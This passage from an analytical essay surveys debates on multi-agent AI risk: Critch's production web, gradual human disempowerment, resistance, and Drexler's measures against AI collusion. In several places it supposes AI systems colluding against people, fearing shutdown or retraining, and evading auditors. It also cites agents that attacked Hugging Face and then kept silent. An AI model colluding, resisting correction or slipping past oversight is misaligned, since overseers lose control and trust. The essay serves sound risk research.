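Christiano also thought that competition would punish loyal firms only very slowly. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99% of their income, while one group of owners reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the group's share of it has been multiplied by

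*G*^(95/99 − 1).

For an economy 10,000 times larger, this is about 0.69. The group has lost less than a third of its share (Christiano's rough figure was about half) and is nearly 7,000 times richer. Owners who reinvested only half their income would keep about 1% of their original share but would still be about 100 times richer.

This calculation covers only people who own something at the start and whose property stays safe. Someone who lives on wages has nothing to reinvest once the wages stop. Christiano also pointed out that a war can redistribute wealth much faster than differences in saving do.

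Critch agreed that supporting humanity would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. One develops a business culture focused only on efficiency, which makes that society more productive in steps too small to alarm anyone. The other society feels threatened and allows the same culture to grow, until neither society can restrain it.

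Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would do better than people who care about human welfare but invest just as much. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy the efficient culture or invest in it. This explains how the culture would spread once it was ahead but, as Christiano noted, not how it got ahead.

### Machines that can agree to produce more but not to protect people

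Kosoy also argued that if cooperative AIs do better than uncooperative ones, as Critch believed, then firms already have a reason to use them. People could ask loyal AIs that are poor at cooperating to design AIs that are better at it. The loyal AIs would also have a reason to alter themselves if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Kosoy thought it plausible that aligning each AI with its own principal would solve most of the cooperation problem, although she wanted more research on this. Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't propose a joint slowdown to their boards and then negotiate it with other companies.

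Critch's answers suggest that machines would bargain well about simple aims, such as producing more, and badly about complicated ones, such as keeping people safe and in charge. This combination causes the harm, because machines would never build a self-sufficient network if they couldn't cooperate at all, and they would agree to protect their owners if they could cooperate on anything. Better cooperation could therefore leave people worse off if it made supply contracts easier to reach without making agreements on restraint easier too.

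Critch doesn't show that machines would have this weakness, though there are reasons to expect it. A purchasing agent can count the carts that arrive but can't easily check whether a rival's board really reviewed last month's decisions.

A supply contract also needs only two parties, while a slowdown needs nearly every competitor. Suppose each firm is 95% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. Then both parties to a contract will keep it about 90% of the time, but all the firms in a twenty-firm agreement will do so only about 36% of the time. Critch noted that antitrust law may also hinder a slowdown, because competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel.

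On the other hand, pricing programs have learned to avoid undercutting rivals in laboratory markets with few sellers, where each could see the others' prices. If companies had to publish how often people reviewed their software's decisions, an agreement to keep humans in control would be more like those markets.

Kosoy's solution also requires the loyal AIs to be capable enough to design a workable agreement before the boards stop listening to them. Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side, thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

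Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the story needs two failures, misaligned software and people who can't coordinate, and isn't very plausible if either is missing. Critch agreed. Needing both failures makes the production web less likely than a story that needs only one, but it also means people could prevent it by avoiding either failure.

### Gradual disempowerment

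Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves slowly and no AIs coordinate to seize power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

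| | Why it needs people now | How it could stop needing them | Where AIs dealing with each other would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70% | AI does the work, and people lose the income they spend | AI systems choose suppliers and investments, and markets become too fast for people |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and very harmful ones tend to die out with their followers | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas | Ideas pass from one AI to another |
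| States | Governments need citizens' taxes, work and military service | Governments live mainly on taxes from AI profits | Not needed |

Much of this could happen even if no AI preferred to work with other AIs. A firm that replaces its staff with software still removes wages that customers live on, even if it sells only to people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, firms use it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford what they need to survive. This chain would work just as well if AI agents were no better at dealing with each other than with people. Evidence against such an advantage therefore weakens Critch's story more than it weakens the case for gradual disempowerment.

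Dealings between AIs matter more for what the economy produces once people have lost their wages. If AI systems hold more of the money and make more of the purchases, firms will increasingly produce for them, for example by building computing centres. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may still grow richer through shares or government payments, but they direct less and less of the economy. For example, owners might become 100 times richer while their share of the economy falls to 1%. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on.

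In terms of the three kinds of exclusion, relative disempowerment leaves people a good part of the proceeds but takes away most of their control over decisions. Whether that is stable depends on who controls the payments. A shareholder has a legal claim to her dividend, but someone who lives on a government payment needs the government to keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. They cite the political scientist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people largely because the states needed them.

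There is less evidence for an AI-run culture. Kulveit and colleagues discuss "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. So a pattern can spread from one AI to another, but in this case people spread it because they found it interesting.

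Kulveit and colleagues also expect the three systems to weaken each other. People might want to use the state to protect their jobs, but firms that profit from automation can spend some of the profit to influence politicians and public opinion. The researchers therefore don't think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would be enough. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

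Christiano's question about shareholders applies here too. Loyal and very capable AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would help shareholders and voters while they still had some power to act. It would help much less where people disagreed about the goal, since the owner of an automated firm and its former employees could both receive excellent advice and still want opposite policies.

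### Resistance and formal models

Disempowerment will be less gradual if people fight it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the decline worse. Both accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is unlikely because new technologies have repeatedly led people to organise for and against them.

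Expectations alone can change what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over their work may strike, vote for bans or refuse to use it long before it could do so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is approaching. The result could be a reversal, a split between countries that take different paths, or a violent conflict.

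Some resistance is already visible in agent commerce, where many merchants block automated visitors and Amazon sued Perplexity, though mainly for commercial reasons. Jedlička's argument gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but a society that resists could still lose or do itself great harm in the process.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace anyone who resists, which assumes that competition is strong and reaches everywhere. Critch's post makes the same assumption, and one reader doubted it. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that automates too much.

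The available formal models don't settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified model inspired by simulations that Korinek and Suh published in 2024. In the model, firms automate every task within a fixed time, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages wouldn't rule out a later collapse. But the model fixes the pace of automation in advance, so it can't show whether people would slow it down.

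Jedlička discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems keep improving themselves until they reach a technological singularity. The model assumes that only limited resources interfere. In a 2026 model by Cai and colleagues, trade breaks down and powerful AIs end up buying nothing from people, but people have no ownership of the AIs. A more useful model would let people own firms, tax them and vote, and would then show how fast people's influence shrinks.

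### Whether AIs would take sides against people

Agents with different principals pursue different goals, as the supermarket's agent and the cart maker's do. AIs and people could therefore form mixed coalitions based on ownership and interest, as companies and countries do now, even though the fear of exclusion can suggest a contest between all AIs and all people.

Critch expected machines to find common ground across these lines. The parts of each society in charge of production would cooperate so well with each other that they would overwhelm the societies they came from. Each part would be doing what its own society wanted by keeping up with the competition. Dai had suggested that groups with uniform values coordinate better than mixed groups, and systems that all pursue production would have much in common.

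Christiano asked for a concrete example of why, if the US and China both had automated widget industries, an American firm would share what it knows with its Chinese rivals. A firm that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, and the US would also prefer the sale. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But people running those monopolies could make the same deal, and it would benefit the owners on both sides. To turn the two industries against their owners, the machines would need a common goal that they valued more than their own side's profit.

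Two firms that each want to produce more still compete for the same steel, so that goal is not enough. They would need to care about total production, whoever achieved it. An AI might acquire such a goal by accident in training, but it would then be misaligned with its principal, and Kosoy's original objection would apply.

AIs could have a common interest against people if many of them had goals of their own and feared being shut down or retrained. Running similar software might make it easier for them to act on that interest. The evidence so far is mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, but they had little to compete for. The agents in *Project Deal* bargained against each other on behalf of different owners. Experiments in which partners were labelled as AI or human have found no general tendency for language models to favour AIs over people.

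Coalitions of humans and AIs can be dangerous too. Critch cites an example by Grace in which a man called Bob uses an AI to build a thriving business. Together they choose an outcome in which Bob gets his business and the AI shapes the distant future according to its strange values, at everyone else's expense. In the near term, it seems more likely that a few firms and their agents will do well while people without capable agents fall behind.

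Loyal AIs could also fight for their owners. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build automatic systems that answer any attack with total retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether a machine launches the weapons or a person launches them on a machine's advice. The machines in this story cooperate too little rather than too much. Shulman doubted that leaders would leave such a decision entirely to systems that couldn't foresee the danger.

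Shulman was also more optimistic about governments in general. A few large powers control much of the world economy and even more of its AI industry, and they have avoided nuclear war with each other. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, their leaders would learn that they were going to die with everyone else. They would then have every reason to stop it, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He thought that reasonably good alignment between each AI and its principal would remove most of the risk.

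Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system. These are personal estimates from before the current generation of language models, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years.

### Preventing collusion among AI systems

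The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can use very capable AI systems without the systems colluding against them. Collusion, he says, needs particular conditions, many of which designers control. It is easier if the systems interact repeatedly, know who the others are and can predict what they will do. Designers can make it harder by using systems with different training and information, giving each one a limited task, restricting the messages between them, and rewarding some for finding faults in the others' work.

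A plot among AI systems would then be fragile for the same reason as a twenty-firm slowdown, to people's benefit. If each of twenty systems is 95% likely to keep quiet about a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is only about 36%. Copies of one model don't decide independently, as the silence of the OpenAI agents suggests. Systems from different developers should be safer, but perhaps not as safe as the same number of independent systems, since they share some preferences, such as favouring model-written text.

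These precautions also take time and money. Systems that can't talk freely or remember earlier work will be slower at many tasks, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to drop the precautions, the same one that the boards in Critch's scenario have for dropping their meetings. A regulator could remove the advantage of dropping the precautions by requiring them of every firm.

Drexler's measures are best suited to systems that check each other or advise people. They would do less against the production web, because the firms in it don't need to conspire. They buy and sell openly, with their boards' permission, and each contract may be legal. An AI auditor rewarded for exposing secret agreements would find nothing to report. It would catch the problem only if someone told it to look for something else, such as how much of the firms' output still reaches people.
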